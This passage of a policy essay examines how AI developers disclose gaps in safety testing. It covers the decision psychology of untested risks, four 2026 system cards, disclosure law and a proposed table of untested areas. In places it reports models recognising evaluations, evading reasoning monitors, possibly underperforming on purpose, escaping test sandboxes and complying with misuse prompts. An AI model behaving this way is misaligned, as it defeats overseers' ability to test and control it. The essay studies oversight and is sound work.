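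Some public disputes seem to fit the prediction. Critics of GPT-5.4 Pro pointed out that OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology, which made the lack of separate results for the newer model more striking. They would have had reason to object anyway, so the case is only an illustration. The Astra card had no measurement of the contact between agents that OpenAI's staff had seen in Codex. OpenAI was still working on a way to measure it, so readers had no earlier result to compare it with. If the explanation is right, this gap should have bothered them less than an equally serious one where OpenAI had published results for an earlier model.

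Another prediction from the apple experiment is that outside readers will react more strongly to a result that a developer has redacted than to a test that nobody has run, because somebody else knows the redacted result. This reaction would often be reasonable, since a developer has more reason to hide bad news than good.

If comparison mainly raises the value of the better-known option, the managers may hold M back because the comparison makes its predecessor look safer than it is, rather than because M looks more dangerous. They might then keep the predecessor in service with too little supervision. Güney and Newell's results also suggest that a gap would stand out less in a comparison of five models than in one of two.

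Nobody has tested these predictions on people deciding whether to release an AI model. An experimenter could give experienced reviewers the same invented system card and randomly assign each one to also see the predecessor's card, the rival's card or neither. Each reviewer should both estimate the probability of a severe incident and say whether they would release the model, because a comparison could change the decision without changing the estimate.

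### Small wins and rare disasters

Most of these experiments offered people a fair chance of winning a modest sum, whereas a release carries a small chance of a very large loss. People's attitudes to unknown odds depend on the size of the chance and on whether they stand to win or lose. In *An empirical evaluation of descriptive models of ambiguity reactions in choice situations*, Curley and Yates (1989) found that people gave up expected winnings to avoid unknown odds when their chance of winning was near 50% or 75%, but behaved differently near 25%.

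Heath and Tversky report an unpublished study by Parayre and Kahneman that included losses. Participants chose between exact odds and a range centred on the same figure. When they had a 7.5% chance of winning $100, only 12% preferred the exact odds to a range from 0% to 15%. When they had a 7.5% chance of losing $100, 66% preferred the exact odds. When a loss was likely, 22% chose an exact 90% chance of losing and 47% chose a range from 80% to 100%. *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, by Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, describes people seeking ambiguity for unlikely gains and likely losses as a well-documented pattern.

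A severe incident is an unlikely loss, so people should be averse to unknown odds there, as they are in Ellsberg's problem. The difference between gains and losses is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears. But managers may not think of a release as an unlikely loss. If they expect their company to fail unless its next model is a surprise success, they may see a likely loss or an unlikely gain, and the pattern suggests that they will then prefer unknown odds. The stakes are a harder problem, because losing $100 of one's own money is very different from putting thousands of strangers at risk.

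Heath and Tversky also warn that not every such choice is a matter of taste, because vague information can change what people believe. They asked people to imagine insuring a small business against a $100,000 loss, where their best estimate of the probability of a defective product was 1%. Of those told to feel confident in the estimate, 45% expected their next estimate to be higher, compared with 75% of those told that they were very unsure of it.

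That shift can be reasonable. If a manager's best guess at the chance of an untested danger is 1%, but 0.2%, 1% and 5% all seem equally plausible, the average is about 2.1%. The true chance can't be below zero but could be far above the best guess, so a rare, poorly understood danger deserves more weight than the best guess alone would give it. This is true whether or not the manager is comparing the model with another, and even if the manager doesn't mind unknown odds.

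### When a comparison overcorrects

People often neglect missing information. Showing managers a better-tested model whenever they consider a gap might correct for this, but it might also make them give the gap too much weight. Suppose managers would normally count only half of M's untested risk, or 0.3%. A comparison that doubled the weight they give it would bring them to the correct 0.6%, but one that tripled it would bring them to 0.9%. Nobody has measured the neglect or the effect of comparison at a release meeting, so a developer can't know whether one would cancel the other. Comparing M with a less-tested model would make managers neglect the gap even more.

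A strong aversion to unknown odds can also lead to a more dangerous choice. Suppose an old model has a well-studied flaw that gives it a 2% yearly chance of causing a severe incident. Its replacement has a 1% chance from tested dangers, and the developer has good evidence that one untested danger could add at most 0.8 percentage points. The replacement is safer even in the worst case, at 1.8%, but managers who dislike the unknown might keep the old model. Fox and colleagues found that people who know little about a subject sometimes choose a clearly worse bet to avoid relying on facts they lack.

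Managers could limit both errors by writing down a separate estimate for each model before comparing the two, for example in a table of test coverage. Anyone who wants to change an estimate after the comparison should be able to name the evidence for the change. A test result from the predecessor would count as evidence if the two models are similar enough, but the fact that the predecessor had more tests would not.

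## How release reports state gaps and what the law requires

Outsiders who want to compare the test coverage of two models have to rely on the developers' own reports. Developers describe gaps in different parts of these reports, and some explain them much more fully than others. These differences are clearest for evaluation awareness, which four leading developers had to address in reports published between April and November 2026.

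### Four reports on the same problem

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It opens with a list of highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One is that the new Astra showed "more signs of evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. Another is that it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. A third is that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI states the first two prominently, but as facts about the model, and leaves readers to work out that they weaken the third. OpenAI was more direct in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it referred to "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness".

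In its formal decision on GPT-6.2, OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It also rates Astra High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model it has released. The decision mentions the company's "strongest safeguards yet" but not evaluation awareness or the weaker monitoring, both of which could matter for the ratings. Scores on the tests for the High biology rating fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worried that the model might be performing badly on purpose. It seems more likely that the model just hadn't improved at biology, but OpenAI had already conceded that it probably couldn't detect deliberate underperformance in GPT-6 Astra.

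Anthropic went further in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It said it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing, and research into the model's inner workings.

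Readers still can't tell how much the suspicion affected any particular result. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Some of that improvement could come from the model recognising the test. But Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, 3.3%, while voicing less suspicion, so suspicion is probably not the whole explanation.

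Google published two documents about Gemini 4 Argon in October, a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that the limitations listed in the card were only hallucinations, slowdowns and timeouts. The safety gaps are in the longer report. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a heading for evaluation awareness under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not under cybersecurity or manipulation. Mowshowitz thought the model's evaluation awareness was much higher than that of earlier Gemini models and that the evidence about its effects was mixed.

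xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states the problem most precisely. In an automated audit, Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test 9% of the time. The card describes this as low but not negligible, and adds that it "does not rule out unverbalized awareness". Counting these mentions can't show whether the model suspected a test without saying so. But xAI put this caveat in the middle of a results section, and the card has no limitations section where a reader might look for it.

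### Gaps in the results tables

xAI released Grok 4.20 in two modes, one with a single agent and one with several agents working together. The four results tables in the card contain 25 measurements. xAI reports six of them for the multi-agent mode and omits the other 19, including every result on dangerous capabilities and the whole alignment audit. It explains one omission, saying that the test of whether the model lies under pressure requires changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions) that interfere with the instructions for each agent.

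xAI does state near the beginning that it normally tested the single-agent mode, so it hid nothing. But it doesn't argue that single-agent results are good proxies for the other mode, as OpenAI at least did for GPT-5 Pro. Several agents working together might well do better on a hacking challenge than one. The card also defines its weapons category as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, then reports tests for only the first two. The stated reason for concentrating on biology is that biological weapons could do the most harm, but xAI says nothing specific about the other omissions.

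xAI concludes that with safeguards, Grok 4.20 does not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations". This conclusion mentions none of the missing results, nor a measured one that got worse. When system prompts encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along in 32% of the audit's agentic scenarios, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. The text also puts the model below the human baseline on a test of genetic cloning problems, while the table beside it shows 67% for the model and 60% for people. A reader who skipped the tables would come away with the wrong result.

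Anthropic's biology tests show a less obvious kind of gap. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, and graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes passages of the system card that also mention "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes partly to its products and tools rather than the model. If poor tools held the teams back, the exercise understates what they could do with better ones. In its overall conclusion, Anthropic mentions the model's strength in literature review and its poor judgment of novelty, but not the tool problems. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision.

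The table takes one gap from each report.

| Report | Gap | Where it appears | Words used | Reason given | In the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | The model may recognise tests | Opening summary | "more signs of evaluation awareness" | Not in the summary | No |
| Mythos 5.2 | Tool problems in a biology exercise | Body | "significant operational issues" | Yes, in part | Not in the exercise's conclusion |
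| Gemini 4 Argon | Thresholds not ruled out | Executive summary | "cannot rule out" | Yes, a step up in ability | Yes, with the safeguards added |
| Grok 4.20 | Few results for the multi-agent mode | Body and tables | "do not report results" | For one of 19 | No |

Only Google ties a testing gap to its release decision. In the executive summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it can't rule out that the model is "approaching" three thresholds, for serious cyberattacks, information about biological weapons, and evading human oversight, and that it added safeguards in response. The wording is still cautious, because Google doesn't admit that the model may have crossed these thresholds.

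*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of older system cards, proposes that an outside reader should be able to trace a measurement to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. In these four reports, the last step is the hardest to follow. OpenAI and xAI both publish a measurement and a decision, but a reader can't tell how much the gap in testing affected the decision, or whether anyone considered it.

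Some useful admissions appear in descriptions of method that few people read closely. In an August update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests, such as those for forbidden content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting because most usage happens there, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores don't show how a model behaves when it reasons longest. The difference could be important, because about half of Apollo's samples from GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting expressed awareness of a test.

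Readers may also have to check older documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card lists a few general faults and refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for more on known limitations.

### How often developers publish nothing

These four companies publish more than most. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, looked for safety test results for 857 Chinese model releases and found them for 31, or 3.6%. Only nine had results available by launch. Many of the releases were presumably small models or variants of others, and a developer may have tested a model without publishing anything. Even so, someone choosing among these models usually has no published list of the tests run or the gaps that remain.

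The AI Transparency Atlas, an audit of model documentation, found a similar pattern in a sample of 100 model cards. Safety categories often appeared in fewer than half of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades companies on their overall safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received a D or lower. These grades cover much more than disclosure, so a company could improve its grade without reporting any gaps.

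Large American developers have also released leading models without a safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit. Weeks later Google published a model card, which an AI governance expert called "meager". Google then said it would publish fuller reports "once per model family", according to Fortune. The same expert worried that specialised versions would get no separate results, even though they can behave quite differently from the original model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20.

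Both companies have improved their reporting. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, many of them for smaller or specialised versions. The Gemini 4 Argon card is dated October 13, the same day as Dragan and Popa's (2026) safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. xAI now publishes results for behaviour, misuse and dangerous capabilities in one document. But a card published on time can still leave out most of the results for one mode of a product, as the Grok 4.20 card does.

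### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with further duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. When one of these larger developers releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

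These duties don't require a company to list the assessments it didn't carry out. A company that ran three tests and skipped ten can summarise only the three. The law is also unclear about versions such as GPT-5.4 Pro, since a Pro setting may not count as a new or substantially modified model.

Two other provisions come closer to covering testing gaps. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks, so a company that promised a test and skipped it would be in breach. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could be liable if it wrote that it had tested every version when it had not, but a case would be much harder to make if it tested only the base version and wrote nothing about the others.

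SB 53 is stricter about redactions. A company that removes information from a required document, for instance to protect a trade secret, must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows. If a company redacts a bad result, readers can therefore see that something was removed, but this rule doesn't alert them to tests that nobody ran.

Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The watchdog complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards, not a failure to report a testing gap.

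New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A large untested area might then have counted against a release even if the developer disclosed it. Later amendments dropped the ban, brought the law close to California's SB 53, and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act requires developers to report the assessments they made and the results.

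### The European code and its safety margins

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) deals with gaps more directly. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's mandatory duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

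Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must allow for limits and uncertainties in the evidence, such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and for the possibility that users will get around safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts a yearly risk of up to 1% and estimates the risk at 0.6%. If it thinks weak testing could have made that estimate too low by a factor of 1.5, the risk could be 0.9%, and it can go ahead. If the factor could be 2, the risk could be 1.2%, so it needs better tests or stronger safeguards first. Under the code, signatories choose both the limit and the factor, so a company in a hurry could choose a small factor.

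The company must then write a model report that justifies its decision, describes the margin, and sets out its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. METR similarly suggested in 2025 that Anthropic state which evidence would change the conclusion. The full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. A company could therefore describe a gap fully to the regulator but leave it out of the model card that customers read.

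Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of such models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There seem to be few, if any, public penalties in Europe or California for failing to report a gap in safety testing.

### The unpublished federal framework

The US government has its own testing framework, but outsiders don't know how it deals with gaps in testing. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finished the framework by early August but had not published it. Participation is voluntary, and neither side has to disclose the results or even that a review took place.

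OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Readers can't tell from his statement whether the reviewers tested anything OpenAI had not. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework. Publishing the list of tests might help people prepare for them. That would be a reason to keep some details secret, but it would not explain why the general standards are secret too.

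| Rules | Must a developer name a gap? | Who would see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not directly, but it may not mislead | The public | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not directly | The public | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU Code and AI Act | Yes, as uncertainties and a safety margin | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
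| US federal framework | Unknown | The government | None, because it is voluntary |

### Why candour can cost more than silence

A developer that states a gap gives its critics something to quote. The 19 missing results for Grok 4.20 are easy to count because xAI printed the results it had for each mode and marked some of the blanks with dashes. The card would have looked tidier but told readers less if xAI had left out the multi-agent mode. Rivals can also use a stated gap in their sales pitches, investors may worry about it, and plaintiffs can cite it as evidence that the company knew about a danger.

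Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting a gap would cost a company $5 million in lost business. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, which would cost $40 million. Keeping quiet then costs $4 million on average, $1 million less than admitting the gap. Admitting it would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 12.5%.

California's maximum penalty hardly changes this. Even if every discovery led to a $1 million fine, the expected cost of silence would rise only to $4.1 million. A European fine could change it more, since 3% of turnover is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, and a 1% chance of that fine adds $6 million to the expected cost. But the fine applies only if the silence breaks a rule, and the duty in Europe is mainly to tell the AI Office.

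The usual reply is that readers should assume the worst about a company that says nothing, which would give companies a reason to disclose gaps even without a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument in 1981, in work on sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Suppose four developers each have an untested area, with true risks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale. If all four say nothing, readers assume the average, 2.5. The developer with a risk of 1 gains by explaining why its gap is small. The average for the other three is then 3, so the developer with a risk of 2 discloses too, and then the one with 3. Readers can conclude that the last silent developer has a risk of 4.

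This works less well if speaking up has drawbacks. If those drawbacks are equivalent to 0.8 points, the first two developers still gain from speaking up. The third would improve its reputation by only half a point, from 3.5 to 3, so it stays silent along with the fourth. Readers then overestimate the risk from the third developer and underestimate the risk from the fourth, which should worry them most.

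The argument also depends on readers knowing that the developer has something to disclose, but they often don't know this when there is a test gap. A missing result could mean that the company never thought of the test, decided it wasn't worth running, or ran it and disliked the result. Readers faced this uncertainty with GPT-5.4 Pro. Developers also can't easily prove that a gap is small, because they lack the evidence they would need.

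Readers can reasonably distrust a company that stops publishing a result it used to publish, or that omits a test all its rivals report. They can infer much less when omitting results is normal. About 96% of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis examined came without safety test results, so missing results are weak evidence that one of those models is dangerous. Experiments suggest that people are often not suspicious enough when information is withheld. A legal duty to report on every danger in a developer's own framework, including those it had not tested, would give readers better grounds for suspicion, because a missing entry would then be a violation.

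## Whether readers notice gaps and how reports can be designed

A duty to report untested dangers would achieve little if readers overlooked the entries. Consumer researchers have studied a similar problem since the early 1990s by describing products to people and leaving out important features. They usually find that people judge the products as if nothing important were missing, a tendency called omission neglect.

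### Judging a product by the features described

*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1992 experiment in which people rated a camera after reading either a few favourable facts about it or many. Participants with little or moderate knowledge of cameras were as favourable and as confident after the short description as after the long one. They became more cautious only when the researchers made them aware that something important was missing.

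The researchers ran the 2003 experiments to find the reason. In the first, 171 students read four comments about a touring bicycle. Some read about features such as cornering and frame strength, and others about features such as warranty and weight. The researchers then took the text away and asked which features matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other group had seen. The description had influenced which features they thought a buyer needs to know about. Similarly, someone who learns about AI safety testing from a system card may assume that the tests in it are the important ones.

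Students who knew little about bicycles showed the largest difference, naming on average 2.31 features that were described and 1.00 that were not. Those who did well on a test of bicycle knowledge named 2.22 described features and 1.78 others. That difference could easily be chance, but there were only 18 students in this group. People who approve AI releases know far more about AI than most students know about bicycles. Still, a release involves biology, hacking and the behaviour of agents, and few managers are experts in all three.

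Comparison also seemed to help readers notice gaps. In the second experiment, 83 students read about a car with three good features. Those who saw only this car rated it 1.29 on a scale from −4 to 4, while those who also read about a second car, described by six other features, rated it 0.66. The second description seems to have reminded them what they hadn't learned about the first car, though part of the drop may have come from the second car sounding better. Their confidence didn't fall significantly.

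The third experiment tested whether it helps to set a standard before judging. Ninety-eight business students read about three features of a car and then divided 100% of the weight among the features that should count. One group's list had those three features plus "all other attributes", and the other's had nine features plus the same category. The short-list group gave the three described features 80.8% of the weight, and the long-list group gave them 34.7%. By the long-list group's standard, the short-list group should have put about 65% into "all other attributes", but it put only 19% there. Mechanics made the same mistake with the pruned fault tree. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues report that the long list also led to lower ratings of the car, although they print the two averages, 1.65 and 0.31, in the opposite order.

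People can also forget that something was missing. *The benefits of deciding now and not later* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1991 experiment in which people read favourable facts about a bicycle's ride and handling but nothing about its durability. Those who judged its durability a week later rated it higher, and were more confident, than those who judged it immediately. They no longer realised that they had been told nothing about it. In three experiments of their own, Hernandez and colleagues taught people about a product and then offered them incompletely described options. People who chose a week later noticed fewer omissions, felt surer and were less likely to put off the choice. A manager who reads about a gap a week before a release meeting could be overconfident for the same reason, so managers should have the list of gaps in front of them when they decide.

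The wording of a gap probably also affects whether readers notice it. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* that people notice omissions more often when they think concretely or judge something close in time. Readers should therefore be more likely to notice a gap described as "Nobody has tested whether one user's agents contact each other" than one described as "multi-agent evaluation has limitations". Four experiments with 476 people in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) suggest that a good mood helps too, but developers have little control over their readers' moods.

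Most of these participants had to notice for themselves that something was missing. An acknowledged gap is more like the warning in the camera experiment, which made people more cautious. Walters and colleagues' prompt to list unknowns had a similar effect. These results suggest that admitting gaps can make readers more cautious, provided they see the admission and remember it.

### What readers infer from silence

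If a developer says nothing about a danger, readers could assume the worst, as the theory of Grossman and Milgrom predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player could disclose private information or stay silent, and another had to guess what it was. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players who had to guess weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had correctly predicted this lack of suspicion.

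Readers of system cards seldom learn what an omitted test would have found, so they have little chance to become more suspicious with experience.

Sah and Read (2020), in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, studied how the wording used to describe missing information changes what people infer. They asked 493 people to imagine looking for a doctor whose profile lacked one of five patient ratings. City averages for these ratings ranged from 78 to 85. People estimated the missing rating at 77.0 when the researchers said they had removed it at random, and at 75.9 when they said the doctor "did not provide" it. That difference could be chance, even though only the second explanation gives a reason for suspicion. The estimate fell to 70.4 when the researchers said the doctor had "refused to provide" the rating.

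In a second experiment, 1,104 people saw a doctor's profile and said how likely they were to choose that doctor, from 0 to 100. The profiles differed in the doctor's trustworthiness score, which ranged from 51 to 99 among local doctors. The average likelihood was 35 when the profile showed a score of 52, and 49 when it said the doctor had refused to give the score. A doctor with nearly the lowest score would therefore attract more patients by refusing to reveal it. When the score was blank or its row was missing, people were about as likely to choose the doctor as when they saw a score of 75. People assumed the worst only when the refusal was very obvious and they could compare several profiles side by side.

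A dash in a table of test results, like those in xAI's card for Grok 4.20, is similar to the blank rating, so readers will probably treat the missing result as average. If the developer writes "not tested" instead, some readers will think less of the model, which is the right reaction if the danger matters. But a rival that leaves out the whole row may avoid this reaction.

The doctor's rating existed, but nobody knows the result of a safety test that hasn't been run. This difference matters because a developer that is hiding a bad result deserves more suspicion than one that ran out of time. Yet people barely distinguished a rating removed at random from one the doctor hadn't provided, so a report should state plainly whether the developer ran a test and withheld the result or never ran it.

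### Whether admitting a gap costs trust

Developers may fear that readers will stop trusting a report that admits ignorance. Van der Bles and colleagues examined a similar fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 people facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and numerical ranges reduced it little.

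This suggests that a developer should give numbers where it has them. "No sabotage in 300 runs of up to eight hours" is more informative than "limited testing of long tasks", and may reduce readers' trust less. However, the experiments concerned uncertain figures, whereas an untested danger may have no figure. A company selling a model also has more to gain from readers' trust than a statistics office does, so readers may react differently.

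Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person making it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of coins in jars they could see only briefly, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jars up close. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses and the guessers didn't know this, they suggested about $20. When the guessers did know, the advisers suggested about $24. Guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but too little, and their guesses were further from the truth than without it.

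Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may have wanted to offset the discount they expected. They may also have felt morally licensed, that is, free to act in their own interest because they had given fair warning. A developer that has admitted a gap could similarly feel that the reader now bears the risk, and release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Unlike the advisers, who couldn't change how they were paid, a developer can close a gap in its testing. Sah and Read describe a study in which restaurants improved after hygiene ratings began, and improved more where the law required them to display the result. A 2014 laboratory study by Sah and Loewenstein also found that disclosure can improve conduct. Disclosure seems more likely to help when the discloser can fix the problem and others will see whether it has.

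### Medicines with listed gaps

The European Union already requires drug companies to list gaps in what they know about a medicine's safety. A company that wants to sell a new medicine submits a risk management plan, which lists known risks, potential risks and "missing information", meaning uses or groups of patients for which the company doesn't know enough about safety. The December 2020 plan for Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine listed use in pregnancy, use in people with weakened immune systems and long-term safety, among others, as missing information.

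The plan also describes the follow-up studies meant to fill these gaps, with their aims and due dates. Regulators can make some studies a condition of approval. When the data arrive, the company can ask to remove a gap from the list. The European Medicines Agency, which oversees the process, publishes a summary of each plan for the public.

In 2017 the agency narrowed the list. A company now has to include a group of patients excluded from its trials only if there is some reason to think the medicine's safety might differ in that group. This keeps the list short, but it relies on somebody judging correctly which untested groups matter. Regulators check that judgment for medicines and can refuse approval, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves which gaps matter.

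### Reporting standards for AI tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover, for example, which version of a model the developer tested, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how well human experts do. One criterion requires a report either to give results under important variations, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that nobody tested those variations. To get full credit for an omission, the developer must also explain it.

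Leaving out a variation can do a lot of harm. OpenAI's report on o3 gave it a score of 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. On a harder version, where models had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio, which made the test, recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so this wasn't a lapse by OpenAI. But readers who saw equal scores could easily have concluded that the models were equally capable.

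Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the o3 report and to reports on Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part. None of the reports gave concrete conditions under which the developer would change its conclusion about the model's abilities. Google's report also lacked scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

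STREAM covers the tests a developer ran in detail, but it doesn't show dangers that nobody tested for. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a shorter format in *EvalCards*, with fixed fields for abilities, languages, safety tests and outside risk assessments. They write "N.A" wherever they can't find public information, and the entire safety row reads "N.A" in their cards for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0. This makes a large omission easy to notice, but "N.A" could mean either that nobody ran a test or that the developer kept the results private. A single row for safety also can't show which dangers are missing.

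*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly named system that works automatically and on a much larger scale. It collects about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and flags the information missing from each. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary. The system can only flag gaps in results that have been published.

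| Design | Starting point | Shows untested conditions? | Shows dangers with no test? | Sets a date for follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines plan | Uses and patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| STREAM | Tests the developer ran | Yes | No | No |
| EvalCards | Fixed fields | Partly | Only if all safety tests are missing | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results | Missing settings only | No | No |

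Only the medicines plan starts from what people need to know. Developers could start a system card the same way and use STREAM for the details of each test.

### One page for an invented model

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron 2 on February 1. The model has a Max setting that makes eight attempts at each question and picks the best. The developer puts this page at the front of the system card and shows it to the managers when they decide whether to release the model.

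| Untested area | Reason | Nearest evidence | Coverage for Heron 1 | Finding that would change the decision | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology with the Max setting | Not run; needs a week | Standard setting scored 22%; warning line is 50% | Tested | 50% or more: no Max without stronger biology filters | Head of biology tests | February 8 |
| Contact between one user's agents | No test exists yet | Staff saw 6 cases in 2,000 tasks | Not tested | Over 1% of tasks: one agent per user | Head of agent safety | March 15 |
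| Chemical weapons | Not run; outside laboratory is booked | Biology scores only | Two tests, both below the line | Either score above the line: add chemical filters | Head of chemistry tests | March 31 |
| Sabotage in tasks longer than a day | Not run; needs six weeks | None in 300 runs of up to eight hours | Tested up to two hours | One confirmed case: no unsupervised long tasks | Head of alignment | April 30 |

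The page could change the decision before anyone runs another test. Eight attempts could raise a 22% success rate to as much as 86%, so the standard score can't rule out a result above 50%. Managers should therefore release the standard setting on February 1 and hold Max until at least February 8. The chemical row is harder to decide because Heron 1's low scores are only some reassurance if Heron 2 is much more capable. In that case, the managers might add the chemical filters now and remove them later if the test results are good.

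Naming each area separately should prevent people from grouping all the gaps under "other risks", as the students with the short list of car features did. Without a stated reason for each gap, readers can't distinguish an unfinished test from a hidden result. If the reason is "no test exists yet", outside researchers also learn where a new test would be useful.

The closest evidence gives readers a number and its limits. If there was no sabotage in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and it could be higher on longer tasks. For the agents, six cases in 2,000 tasks is a rate of 0.3%, but that includes only the cases staff happened to notice.

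The Heron 1 column relies on the same effect as the second car, which made students notice what they didn't know about the first. The comparison needs care, because Fox and Tversky's work suggests that comparing can also make people overrate a gap. In the second row, it could make readers underrate the gap, since they may relax when they see that nobody tested the older model either.

The column of findings supplies what Reed and colleagues found missing from all three reports. To fill it in, the developer must choose a threshold before it knows the result, when it has less reason to choose a convenient one.

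Naming an owner and a date is meant to counter moral licensing, because admitting a gap then gives somebody work to do. The medicines plan is a precedent for the dates, and a near date may also make people think more concretely. Naming an owner seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker because none of the experiments described here tested it.

### How the page could fail

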